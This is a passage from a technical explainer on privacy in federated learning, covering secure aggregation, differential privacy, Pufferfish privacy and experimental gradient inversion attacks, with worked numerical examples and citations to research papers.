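If client 3 drops out before sending anything, the server's total is 20 + 32 = 52, which still includes the masks that client 3 should have cancelled. These masks add up to 145, or 45 after the wrap-around, and subtracting 45 leaves 7, the correct sum for the other two clients. To let the server compute the missing masks, each client splits its secret key into pieces in advance and gives one to every other client. Any t of those clients can then supply enough pieces for the server to rebuild the key.

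But client 3 may only have been slow. If its message, 63, arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can compute 63 + 145 = 208 and recover client 3's value, 8. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own and splits that mask's seed among the other clients. For each client, the remaining clients help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the second mask, but never both.

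Bonawitz and colleagues proved that an honest-but-curious server colluding with fewer than t clients learns nothing except the sum of the other clients' updates. The simulator in their proof also receives the lists of clients that responded at each stage, so the server is in effect also allowed to learn who took part. A variant that protects against malicious servers adds another round of messages and a registry of client identities that keeps the server from inventing clients. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million entries, the protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected.

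With truly random masks, the two distributions are exactly equal. With masks generated from short seeds, the guarantee holds only against an attacker with limited computing power. An attacker who recorded the messages and later solved the Diffie–Hellman problem could recover the seeds and remove the masks. Skalka and colleagues point out that protocols that rely on computational assumptions don't satisfy noninterference modulo output, which requires exact equality. Secure aggregation with seeded masks satisfies only the weaker, computational version.

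### When the permitted release is the secret

A server that colludes with the clients holding 0.2 and 0.5 still learns the third number by subtracting theirs from the sum. The protocol has not failed, and the theorem by Bonawitz and colleagues covers this coalition when t = 3. Noninterference up to the sum compares only inputs that have the same sum and the same data for the colluding parties. If the sum is 1.5, the third number must be 0.8, so there is no second input to compare and the definition holds trivially.

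*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) states the guarantee for a server that colludes with any strict subset of the clients, which includes all clients but one. In that case, revealing "nothing beyond the sum" does not protect the last client, because the coalition can subtract its own values from the sum. Smaller coalitions learn less. In an example from *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024), participants who know two of the four models in a sum can work out the sum of the other two, but not either model individually. To handle the worst case, the definition in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) lets a coalition of all clients but one learn the last client's value only with random noise added.

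Several sums can reveal a client's number without any collusion. As with the successive models 0.35 and 0.5, two sums that differ in one participant give away that participant's number. The server doesn't even need such a pair of rounds. Suppose the three clients take part in pairs. With a step size of 1 each client sends its own number in every round, so the server receives three sums:

- clients 1 and 2: 0.7
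- clients 1 and 3: 1.0
- clients 2 and 3: 1.3

The three pair sums total 3.0 and count each client twice, so the three clients' numbers add up to 1.5. Subtracting each pair's sum from 1.5 gives the individual numbers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. In real training, a client's update changes between rounds as the model changes, so these equations hold only approximately.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) presents an attack that uses the summed updates from many rounds and records of how often each client took part to reconstruct which clients were in each round. It then solves for the individual updates. The attack breaks no cryptography, since the protocol is meant to reveal each sum.

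Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate the same problem with credit cards. A policy might allow a shop to log four digits of a card number at each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number. The policy limits what each release contains but not who controls the release. Under a stricter requirement called robust declassification, an attacker who interferes with the system must learn no more than one who only watches. A malicious server that picks the clients for each round can choose which sums it receives, so plain secure aggregation doesn't meet that requirement.

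Even a single sum can reveal too much. If everyone knows that the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a sum of 3 shows that all three clients hold 1. Larger models make this more likely because their updates have more entries. Suppose the model has three weights and learns the means of x, x² and x³, so that a client holding x sends all three powers. The server receives the sums 1.5, 0.93 and 0.645. These determine the equation

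t³ − 1.5t² + 0.66t − 0.08 = 0,

whose solutions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The server then knows every number and lacks only the information about who holds which. Bonawitz and colleagues describe their protection in similar terms: the server may learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. That is little comfort if the word is the user's surname.

A definition based on permitted release doesn't rule this out, because permitting a release also permits the release of anything that can be computed from it. Sabelfeld and Sands note that if a policy allows a program to publish a reversible function of a secret, the definition also lets the program publish the secret itself. They give the example of encryption, where publishing the ciphertext is very different in practice from publishing the secret, because recovering the secret requires a key. Allowing a client to reveal its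 gradient likewise allows it to reveal any record that the gradient determines, however hard that record is to compute.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes Google's newest aggregation protocol, which no longer releases the exact sum. Google plans to use the protocol for statistics about Android's on-device safety features. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which includes random noise. Subtracting one total from another therefore gives only a noisy estimate of a client's number, and the noise can be made large enough to protect that number meaningfully.

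### Letting the distribution change a little

Noise has a cost, and some theorems try to put a lower limit on it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, consider an honest-but-curious attacker who has a prior belief about a client's data and revises it after seeing the client's protected update. The privacy leakage ε_p is the distance between the two beliefs, averaged over clients. The utility loss ε_u is how much worse the model performs because of the protection. Their theorem is

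C₁ ≤ ε_p + C₂ε_u,

where C₁ is the average distance the attacker's belief would move if the updates were unprotected.

The proof compares three of the attacker's beliefs: the prior, the belief after a protected update and the belief after an unprotected one. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first and the third is at most the sum of their distances to the second. If the protected update hardly moves the attacker's belief, it must differ a lot from the unprotected update. To conclude that this hurts the model, Zhang and colleagues assume that the protected model has only a limited chance of landing close to the best possible performance. This assumption excludes tasks in which most models are about equally good.

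Changing one client at a time proves less about leakage but needs no such assumption. It shows that a model with zero leakage can't depend on the data, whatever the attacker believes and however performance is measured. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues also covers partial leakage, but its constants limit its use for design. C₂ depends on the protection method, so changing the method to reduce leakage also changes the trade-off. Because ε_p averages leakage over clients, one client whose data leak completely adds less than 0.001 to it in a federation of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues note that the definition could use the largest leakage of any client instead.

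The theorem doesn't cover secure aggregation, because the formula for C₂ divides by how much the protection changes the distribution of the combined model, and secure aggregation leaves that model unchanged apart from rounding. Its main drawback is extra computation and communication. A follow-up, *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), adds efficiency as a third quantity and argues that, in certain scenarios, leakage, utility loss and efficiency loss can't all be close to zero.

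These results leave open how to limit what each client reveals while still letting the clients jointly determine the model. The step-by-step proof suggests an answer. Suppose changing one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a. Then changing n clients' data, one client at a time, changes that probability by at most n × a. If a is as tiny as cryptographers require, n × a is tiny too, so the computational version of strict noninterference also rules out learning.

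Limiting the ratio works better, and differential privacy does this. Suppose changing one client's data can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most 1.01. If 6,500 clients take part, the limit for changing everyone's data is 1.01 to the power of 6,500, or about 10²⁸. The clients together can therefore determine the result almost completely, even though each one can barely affect it. With only three clients the limit is 1.03, so the probability of any outcome would be almost the same whether they held 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 or all held 0.9.

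## Differential privacy as a limit on interference

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to let organisations publish results from a confidential database without exposing the people in it. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and produces an output. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one protected unit, which here means everything that one client holds. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

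Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs. The two datasets can swap places, so the limit works in both directions. At ε = 0.01, changing one client's data can raise the probability of an outcome by about 1%. At ε = 1, it can multiply or divide that probability by up to 2.72.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant:

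Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

In a federated system, M(x) is the observer's view, so a system can satisfy the definition against a stranger who sees only the final model but not against the server.

### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

Publishing the exact sum of the clients' numbers violates differential privacy for every finite ε. The output 1.5 has probability 1 if the clients hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but probability 0 if the last client holds 0.7 instead, so no finite factor bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. Adding random noise large enough to blur the effect of any one client fixes this.

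The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that the published quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. If every number lies between 0 and 1, replacing one changes the sum by at most 1, so the sum has sensitivity 1. This range has to be enforced, because the sensitivity would be infinite if a client could send any number.

The Laplace mechanism, which Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, describe as one of the most common, adds noise whose probability density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. If the true value is f(x), the density of the output y is

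(1/2b) × e^(−|y − f(x)|/b).

The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Between neighbouring datasets, f(x) changes by at most the sensitivity, so |y − f(x)| does too. The exponent therefore changes by at most ε, and the density by a factor of at most e^ε.

For the three clients, Laplace noise with a scale of 1 gives ε = 1 for everything a client holds. If the clients hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the true sum is 1.5, and a published sum of 2 is 0.5 away from it. If the last client holds 0 instead, the true sum is 0.7, and the published sum is 1.3 away. A published sum of 2 is therefore e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely in the first case. The ratio can reach its maximum of e, or about 2.72, only when a client's value changes from 0 to 1.

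This noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, which makes the mean useless for three clients. After division by three, the noise typically shifts a mean of 0.5 by about 0.47. The sensitivity of the sum doesn't grow with the number of clients, so with 6,500 clients the same noise shifts the mean by about 0.0002.

The guarantee and the error also depend on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the server still receives the exact numbers. If each client adds noise of scale 1 to its own message, the guarantee holds against the server too, but the sum contains 6,500 separate draws and the error in the mean rises to about 0.018.

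Gaussian noise usually works better than Laplace noise for long lists of numbers such as model updates. Suppose an update has a million entries and one client can change each of them by 0.001. Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of the absolute changes, which is 1,000, while Gaussian noise is scaled to the Euclidean length of the change, which is only 1.

van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, explain what this leaves for an attacker to do. After division by the sensitivity, the attacker has to decide whether a number y came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or from one centred at 1, both with standard deviation σ. The ratio of the two densities is e^((2y − 1)/2σ²), which has no upper limit as y grows. Gaussian noise therefore never satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, and this is the usual reason for allowing a δ.

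With σ = 1 and ε = 1, the ratio exceeds e only when y is above 1.5, which happens with probability 0.309 if the centre is 1 and 0.067 if it is 0. The δ needed is the amount by which the first probability exceeds e times the second. This is 0.309 − 2.718 × 0.067, or about 0.127, which is far too large. With σ = 4, the same calculation gives a δ of about 0.000003.

Gradients have no natural limit on their length, so clients have to impose one by clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than some constant C to length C. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one clipped gradient, the sum changes by at most C. If they differ by replacing one clipped gradient with another, the sum can change by up to 2C, because the two may point in opposite directions. Both conventions are in use, and the same amount of noise can give a different ε under each.

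A large δ can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a server with 1,000 clients picks one at random and publishes all its data. Replacing one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1/1,000, so the server satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it exposes one client completely every time it runs. Designers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of protected units.

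### From no interference to a little

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) observe in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy with ε = 0 is identical to noninterference. If δ is also 0, the definition requires Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]. Swapping x and x′ gives the opposite inequality, so the two probabilities must be equal, which is probabilistic noninterference for neighbouring inputs. Changing one client's input at a time extends the equality to all inputs, which makes learning impossible.

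With a positive ε, each step of that argument can instead change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so changing K clients' data can change it by a factor of up to e^(Kε). This result is called group privacy. Because the limit grows exponentially with K, the model can depend heavily on what many clients have in common and hardly at all on what distinguishes one of them.

Group privacy also shows how protection weakens for anyone who contributes more than one unit. A person who takes part with a phone and a tablet, each protected at ε, gets 2ε. If a hospital protects each patient's record at ε = 0.1, a group of 1,000 patients gets ε = 100, which is too weak to protect a secret they share. Applying the definition K times also multiplies the additive term δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((K−1)ε). At ε = 1, δ is about 12,800 times as large for a group of ten clients as for one.

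The same measure applies to programs not designed for differential privacy. In Volpano and Smith's two-thread program, the outcome y = 0 is 8/3 times as likely under one value of the secret as under the other. The ratio for y = 1 is smaller, so the program has ε = ln(8/3), or about 0.98, for an observer who sees only the final value. By this measure, it leaks about as much as the noisy sum at a scale of 1.

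An observer who could also see which code each thread still has to run would learn far more, and could rule out one value of the secret after the first step. No finite ε allows this, so the program's modest ε holds only for an observer who cannot see the remaining code.

Research on information flow had a numerical measure of interference two years before differential privacy appeared. In *Approximate Non-Interference*, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky (2004) argued that real systems hardly ever achieve absolute noninterference, and measured how far they fall short. Their ε is the most that the probability of any single result can change when a spy interacts with one version of the system rather than the other. In the two-thread program, y ends as 1 with probability 1/2 or 13/16 depending on the secret, so this ε is 5/16.

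The number of runs a spy needs to tell two programs apart depends on ε. In one example, a result has probability 7/12 under one program and 2/3 under the other, so ε is 1/12. A spy who runs the unknown program 9 times and picks the closer match guesses right about 60% of the time, and with 144 runs, about 84% of the time. If ε is halved, the spy needs about four times as many runs for the same confidence.

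Two systems can look nearly identical when their probabilities are compared by difference and very different when they are compared by ratio. Di Pierro and colleagues take a cash machine that accepts one PIN out of 10,000 and a spy who tries one at random. Two machines with different PINs differ by only 1/10,000 on any result, so they count as almost perfectly confined. But the result that one machine's PIN produced cash has probability 1/10,000 on that machine and 0 on the other, so the pair violates ε-differential privacy for every ε. The pair satisfies the looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 2/10,000. The additive measure therefore corresponds roughly to δ, and differential privacy added the limit on ratios.

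### What an attacker can achieve

Suppose an attacker knows that the data are either x or x′, sees the output and has to say which. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers x. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the probability of that answer when the data are x, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is its probability when they are x′. Applying the definition to S, and then to all the other outputs with the datasets swapped, gives

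TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

The attacker's advantage is TPR − FPR. Adding the two lines and solving for the advantage gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this limit, which is tighter than earlier ones, in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. At ε = 1 and δ = 0 it is 0.462, while an older formula, 1 − e^(−ε), gives 0.632. A still older one, e^ε − 1, gives 1.72, which rules nothing out because an advantage can't exceed 1.

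If x and x′ are equally likely beforehand, the chance of guessing right is half of one plus the advantage:

| ε | Largest factor e^ε | Largest advantage | Best chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.762 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.964 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

At ε = 10, the theorem allows almost perfect guessing. An actual attack may do much worse, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

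The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other client's data. Secure aggregation could not protect the client with 0.8 from the server and the two other clients, who subtracted their 0.7 from the sum. If they see only a noisy sum and don't know the noise, subtracting 0.7 leaves them with 0.8 plus noise. With noise of scale 1, their greatest possible advantage in telling whether the last client holds 0 or 1 is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 0.393, a little below the limit of 0.462. If the client instead reports its 0 or 1 truthfully with probability 0.731, and falsely otherwise, their advantage reaches the limit exactly.

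Even odds are only one possible starting point. If the attacker gives x a probability p beforehand, the limit on its probability afterwards is

1/(1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p)

when δ is 0, a special case of a bound in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022). At ε = 1, a suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%, and a suspicion of 90% to at most 96%. With a positive δ, no such limit holds for every output. The server that publishes one random client's data leaves no doubt about that client. *Bounding Membership Inference* shows that an attacker can be almost certain on rare outputs, and that a limit returns only if the outputs that trigger the accusation are common enough.

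### Measures from information theory

Information theory offers other measures of leakage. Mutual information is the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty about the secret, in bits. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the output improves the observer's best chance of guessing the secret in one try. Pointwise maximal leakage, which Saeidian and colleagues use, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a single output can raise the probability of any value of the secret.

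The two-thread program, with both values of the secret equally likely, scores as follows:

| Measure | Value for the final y |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy | ε = 0.98 |
| Attacker's advantage | 0.31 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.39 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of y = 0 | 0.37 (natural logarithm) |
| Mutual information | 0.08 bits |

The figure of 0.08 bits is small because it is an average and the observer usually learns little, but an average can hide rare, severe leaks. For example, a program that publishes a secret bit once in a thousand runs and otherwise prints nothing has a mutual information of 0.001 bits, yet it does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε.

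Differential privacy with parameter ε limits both the mutual information between the secret and the output and the chance of guessing the secret. The overall probability of an output is a weighted average of its probabilities under each value of the secret. If those probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, none of them can exceed the average by more than that factor. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability given the secret and its overall probability, so it is at most ε in natural-logarithm units, or 1.44ε bits. Seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the secret by at most a factor of e^ε.

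This reasoning treats one client's data as the secret and everyone else's as fixed or independent. The limits are much weaker for the whole database. Tschantz and colleagues report that Barthe and Köpf bounded the min-entropy leakage about an entire database and proved that the bound grows with the database's size. This is group privacy again, and it is not a defect, because a model that revealed almost nothing about the clients collectively would have learned almost nothing from them.

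### Using an output again

Processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless the processing uses the data again. If a function f is applied to the output, the result lies in a set S exactly when the original output lies in the set that f maps into S, and the definition already limits the probability of that set. The server can therefore round the noisy sum, divide it by three, replace a negative value with 0 or give it to an attacker with unlimited computing power without weakening the guarantee.

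This post-processing property matters in training because each model feeds into the next round. Van Dijk and Nguyen point out that a client's new gradient depends on a global model that contains the client's own earlier noisy updates. The privacy accounting already covers those updates, so using them to compute the next gradient does not weaken the protection from the next round's noise.

The next round, however, adds its own privacy loss. If one output has parameter ε₁ and a second has ε₂, the probability of seeing both is a product of two probabilities. These can change by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so the pair has parameter ε₁ + ε₂. This is basic composition, and under the looser (ε, δ) definition the δs add up as well. It still holds if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, provided the second release has parameter ε₂ whatever that answer was.

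Each release also needs fresh randomness. For example, the client that masks its number with a random r keeps ε = 0 over two messages only if it draws a new r for the second.

Publishing the noisy sum twice, each time at ε = 1, gives a combined guarantee of ε = 2. The combined guarantee should be weaker, because an attacker can average the two results and remove some of the noise. Adding ε in this way over 3,000 rounds at ε = 1 would give ε = 3,000, so long training runs need tighter accounting.

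### What the guarantee compares

The definition compares a run on a client's data with a run on different data from the same client. This differs from asking what the output reveals about the client, a distinction Dwork (2011) illustrates with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up. This would happen whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her by giving her a reason to quit. Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part but allows the finding, since ruling it out would make the study pointless.

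Mary's case is easy to accept because the finding is about smokers in general. A disclosure is harder to accept when other people's data reveal a fact about one person. Saeidian and colleagues repeat an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which Bob has a sensitive attribute with a value j between 1 and k, and the database always contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. A query returns the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1. The attacker divides the answer by 10,000, rounds it and learns j almost with certainty. The mechanism worked as intended, because replacing Bob's record alone would have changed the count by at most one, but 10,000 other records change along with Bob's attribute.

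The federated equivalent would be 1,000 thermostats in one building that all record the same temperature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to the sum gives each thermostat ε = 1. But the mean is still accurate to about 0.0014, so anyone who knows that the readings agree learns all of them to that accuracy.

Saeidian and colleagues showed more generally that if the entries of a database are independent, ε-differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the pointwise maximal leakage about each entry to ε. If the entries may depend on each other, this limit can fail almost completely. Their proof uses a database of zeros and ones in which, with some fixed probability, all the other entries copy the first. As the database grows, a noisy count with any fixed ε can reveal nearly as much about the first entry as publishing it would. This remains true even if the probability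 of copying shrinks as an inverse power of the database's size.

The limit on the attacker's advantage also fails when training records are dependent in membership inference, a common test in which the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Humphries and colleagues consider a model trained on patients from one hospital, where the non-members come from other hospitals. The attacker can then succeed by recognising the hospital's characteristics, which the model learns from all the members' records. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio only to e^(nε).

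Their experiments show that this can happen with standard attacks that are given no information about the dependence. They divided US census records into two clusters, trained a small neural network on 10,000 records from one and used 10,000 from the other as non-members. In some cluster experiments, the attacks identified members perfectly even though the training was differentially private. The clusters were an artificial separation, but attack performance also rose with more natural divisions, such as members from a single Texas health region. This is a particular problem for federated learning because clients' data usually differ systematically. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the same warning about applying the limit there.

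### A guarantee about causes

Some researchers concluded from such examples that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent data, or an attacker who already knows every record but one. Others insisted that it assumes nothing. Tschantz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing association with causation.

In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron's record contains information about Ada's genes, so the result can depend on two records that bear on her status. If Ada's record is positive, Byron's is more likely to be positive too, and both raise the expected count. The probability of a result given Ada's record can therefore vary by more than a factor of e^ε.

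If someone changes Ada's record in the database and nothing else, Byron's record stays the same, however closely the two are related, and the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Tschantz and colleagues compare this to changing a variable in a running program with a debugger, which affects later calculations but not earlier inputs. They prove that limiting the effect of every such intervention to this factor, for every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε. Medical researchers call this ratio of probabilities relative risk.

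Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one person's record, but changing the fact that the record describes could have a larger effect. If an experimenter could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both their records might change, and the effect on the result could be twice as large on the logarithmic scale. McSherry, whom Tschantz and colleagues cite, separates secrets about you from secrets that come from you, and differential privacy protects only the second kind.

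This argument shows what the definition guarantees without any assumption about the data, but not whether that guarantee is enough. ε limits the effect of joining a training run, which is the right quantity for a phone owner deciding whether to join. But Ada, who wants to keep her diagnosis from an insurer, may care little whether the insurer inferred it from her record or from her son's.

### Pufferfish and repeated releases

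Pufferfish privacy, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, addresses Ada's concern directly. The designer lists pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Ada has the disease" and "Ada doesn't have the disease", and a set of prior distributions that an observer might hold. For each pair s₁ and s₂ and each prior θ that gives both a positive probability, the mechanism must satisfy

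Pr[M(data) = y | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) = y | s₂, θ].

Pufferfish takes probabilities over the randomness of the data as well as the mechanism, so it accounts for correlations between records. No output can change the odds between a pair of secrets it protects by more than a factor of e^ε. Pufferfish reduces to ε-differential privacy when the set of priors consists of all distributions with independent records and the secrets are the contents of individual records.

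The guarantee can fail under composition. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a mechanism that leaks nothing about the secret in one run but can expose the whole dataset in two. Suppose the secret is whether Bob is ill. The mechanism publishes the real dataset and a decoy, drawn from the prior, in which Bob's status is the opposite. The dataset in which he is ill always comes first. An observer with that prior can't tell which dataset is real, so the odds that Bob is ill stay the same. When the mechanism runs again, the decoy probably changes and the real dataset doesn't, so the observer can identify the real one by comparing the two runs.

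Adding more secrets doesn't restore composition. Bai and colleagues give a second mechanism that protects every bit of a database in a single run but reveals all of them after three runs on average. Adding more priors similar to the first one doesn't restore composition either. It returns if the designer adds enough priors, including ones that nobody considers realistic, but the mechanism then needs so much noise that its results are no longer useful.

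Their main theorems explain why. Suppose a collection of mechanisms satisfies Pufferfish privacy with parameter ε, and the total privacy loss over any number of runs is at most the sum of the individual losses. As the runs accumulate, the outputs identify the dataset that fits them best, and an observer's initial uncertainty about the rest of the data no longer hides anything. The mechanisms must then satisfy additional inequalities that compare the real dataset with a weighted combination of datasets in which the other secret holds. If these inequalities must also hold after post-processing, each combination must reduce to a single dataset, and the inequality becomes the one that defines differential privacy.

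Conversely, Bai and colleagues show that a differentially private mechanism for tabular data satisfies Pufferfish privacy with a larger ε, and that these larger values add up over repeated runs. The increase depends on how many records a secret strongly influences and how far it shifts the probabilities of the others. In a dataset about an infectious disease, a patient's infection would strongly influence the family's records and only slightly affect those of distant acquaintances. Protecting Ada from inferences through her son therefore takes more noise of the same kind and an estimate of how closely their records depend on each other.

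These theorems cover pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, with finitely many possible datasets. Bai and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the version that applies to Gaussian noise.

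## What shared gradients reveal in experiments

Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn, while experiments measure what particular attackers have learned from particular updates. In a model with one weight, the server could read a client's record directly from the client's update. Updates to larger models can expose records too, and for one common kind of layer, recovering a record is almost as simple.

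### Dividing one gradient by another

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies the input x by its weights w and adds a bias b to get z = w·x + b. If c is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the gradient for the weights is c × x and the gradient for the bias is c. The server receives both, so it can recover the whole input by dividing the first by the second. For example, if a record consists of the numbers 0.2 and 0.8 and c is −0.3, the weight gradients are −0.06 and −0.24, the bias gradient is −0.3, and dividing gives 0.2 and 0.8.

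Clients usually average gradients over a batch of records, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of the records. For example, if a client holds two single-number records, 0.2 and 0.8, with bias gradients c = −0.1 and c = 0.3, the weight gradients sum to 0.22 and the bias gradients to 0.2. Their ratio is 1.1, which is larger than either record.

Many networks, however, use the ReLU function, which replaces a negative z with zero, so a record that gives a neuron a negative z contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, division returns that record exactly.

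*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses each recovered record to find others. Suppose a second neuron responds only to the record 0.8 and has a weight gradient of 0.4 and a bias gradient of 0.5. The server divides the first by the second and gets 0.8. It then runs this record through its own copy of the model, finds that the record contributed 0.24 and 0.3 to the first neuron's gradients, and subtracts these amounts. That leaves −0.02 and −0.1, whose ratio gives another record, 0.2. To calculate the contribution, the server also needs the record's label, the correct answer used in training. It tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If the ratio came from a mixture of records, no label fits, so the same check stops the server from subtracting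 a false record.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, random starting weights and a single training step. A server that followed the protocol recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7% at a batch size of 128 and 17.5% at 256. With handwritten digits, it recovered 48.4% at 64 and 1.7% at 128. The attack requires a fully connected first layer, but many image networks begin with convolutional layers. The researchers leave those networks and multi-step local training to future work.

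The attack finds unusual records first, because the neurons that rarely respond tend to respond to records unlike the rest. It recovered 61 images from one batch of 256 before it ran out of neurons with a single unknown record. The first images it recovered were visibly darker than typical ones.

### Searching for data that fit

An older method, which Zhu, Liu and Han introduced in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), doesn't depend on the first layer. The server guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input to bring that gradient closer to the client's. In the one-weight model, a guess of 0.9 would give an update of 0.9. Because the client sent 0.2, the server would lower its guess until the two updates matched. Zhu and colleagues recovered images pixel by pixel and text word by word, but their public code attacked small, simple networks.

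A match identifies the data only if no other data give the same gradient. In a model with one weight, a client that holds 0.2 and 0.8 sends the same update, 0.5, as a client that holds 0.4 and 0.6. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) review and re-test these attacks in *SoK*, and prove that some different batches must give the same gradient when a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights. A batch of 64 colour images of 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. Many models have more weights than that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this ambiguity for them, though Du and colleagues expect reconstruction to fail well before the theoretical limit.

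Local training makes the search harder, because the server sees only the total of several steps and must treat that total as one gradient. Du and colleagues measured the effect with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical. They regard images that score above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Data the client trained on | 1 local step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
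| 4 small images (CIFAR-10) | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 8 small images (CIFAR-100) | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |

When clients trained on several small batches, knowing the batch size made little difference to the attacker. The attacks worked mainly in the early rounds of training, before the model fitted the data well. Even a fairly good reconstruction could miss the private detail. For example, a reconstructed image of a clock kept the clock's outline but did not show the time. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), doubling the image resolution weakened the search more than doubling the batch size did.

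*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* gave the attacker nearly every advantage, with one image, one training step and a known label. Only one of five modern ImageNet models, Swin-T, yielded a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. Small design choices also affected whether the attack worked. One example is batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network by their mean and variance. The attack failed on one version of ResNet-18 when the client computed these statistics from its own images, but worked when the client used stored averages.

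These tests excluded attackers with a model of what the client's images probably look like, and such attackers do better. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, searched for a shrunken image with 3,072 unknown numbers instead of 49,152, then sharpened the result with a network trained on public photographs. Their clients trained on batches of 16 for five local epochs (full passes over the data). The older search failed on these updates, while theirs produced images that resembled the originals, and the average LPIPS score fell from about 0.7 to 0.2. They call the results visually similar, although Du and colleagues would consider an image unrecognizable well before its score reached 0.2. Scores for images of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the disagreement shows that whether an attack is reported as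 a failure can depend heavily on the cutoff.

### Text and partial updates

Because a language model's vocabulary is finite, an attacker can check each token, a word or part of a word, against the gradient, rather than adjusting a guess gradually as with pixels. The model turns each token into a vector. The gradient of a layer that receives those vectors is a sum of products c × x, one for each token, where x is the token's vector, so it consists of combinations of the client's token vectors. The attacker can keep the tokens whose vectors could have produced those combinations. This works only while the batch has fewer distinct tokens than each vector has entries. Otherwise, the combinations can fill the whole space, and the attacker can't rule out any token.

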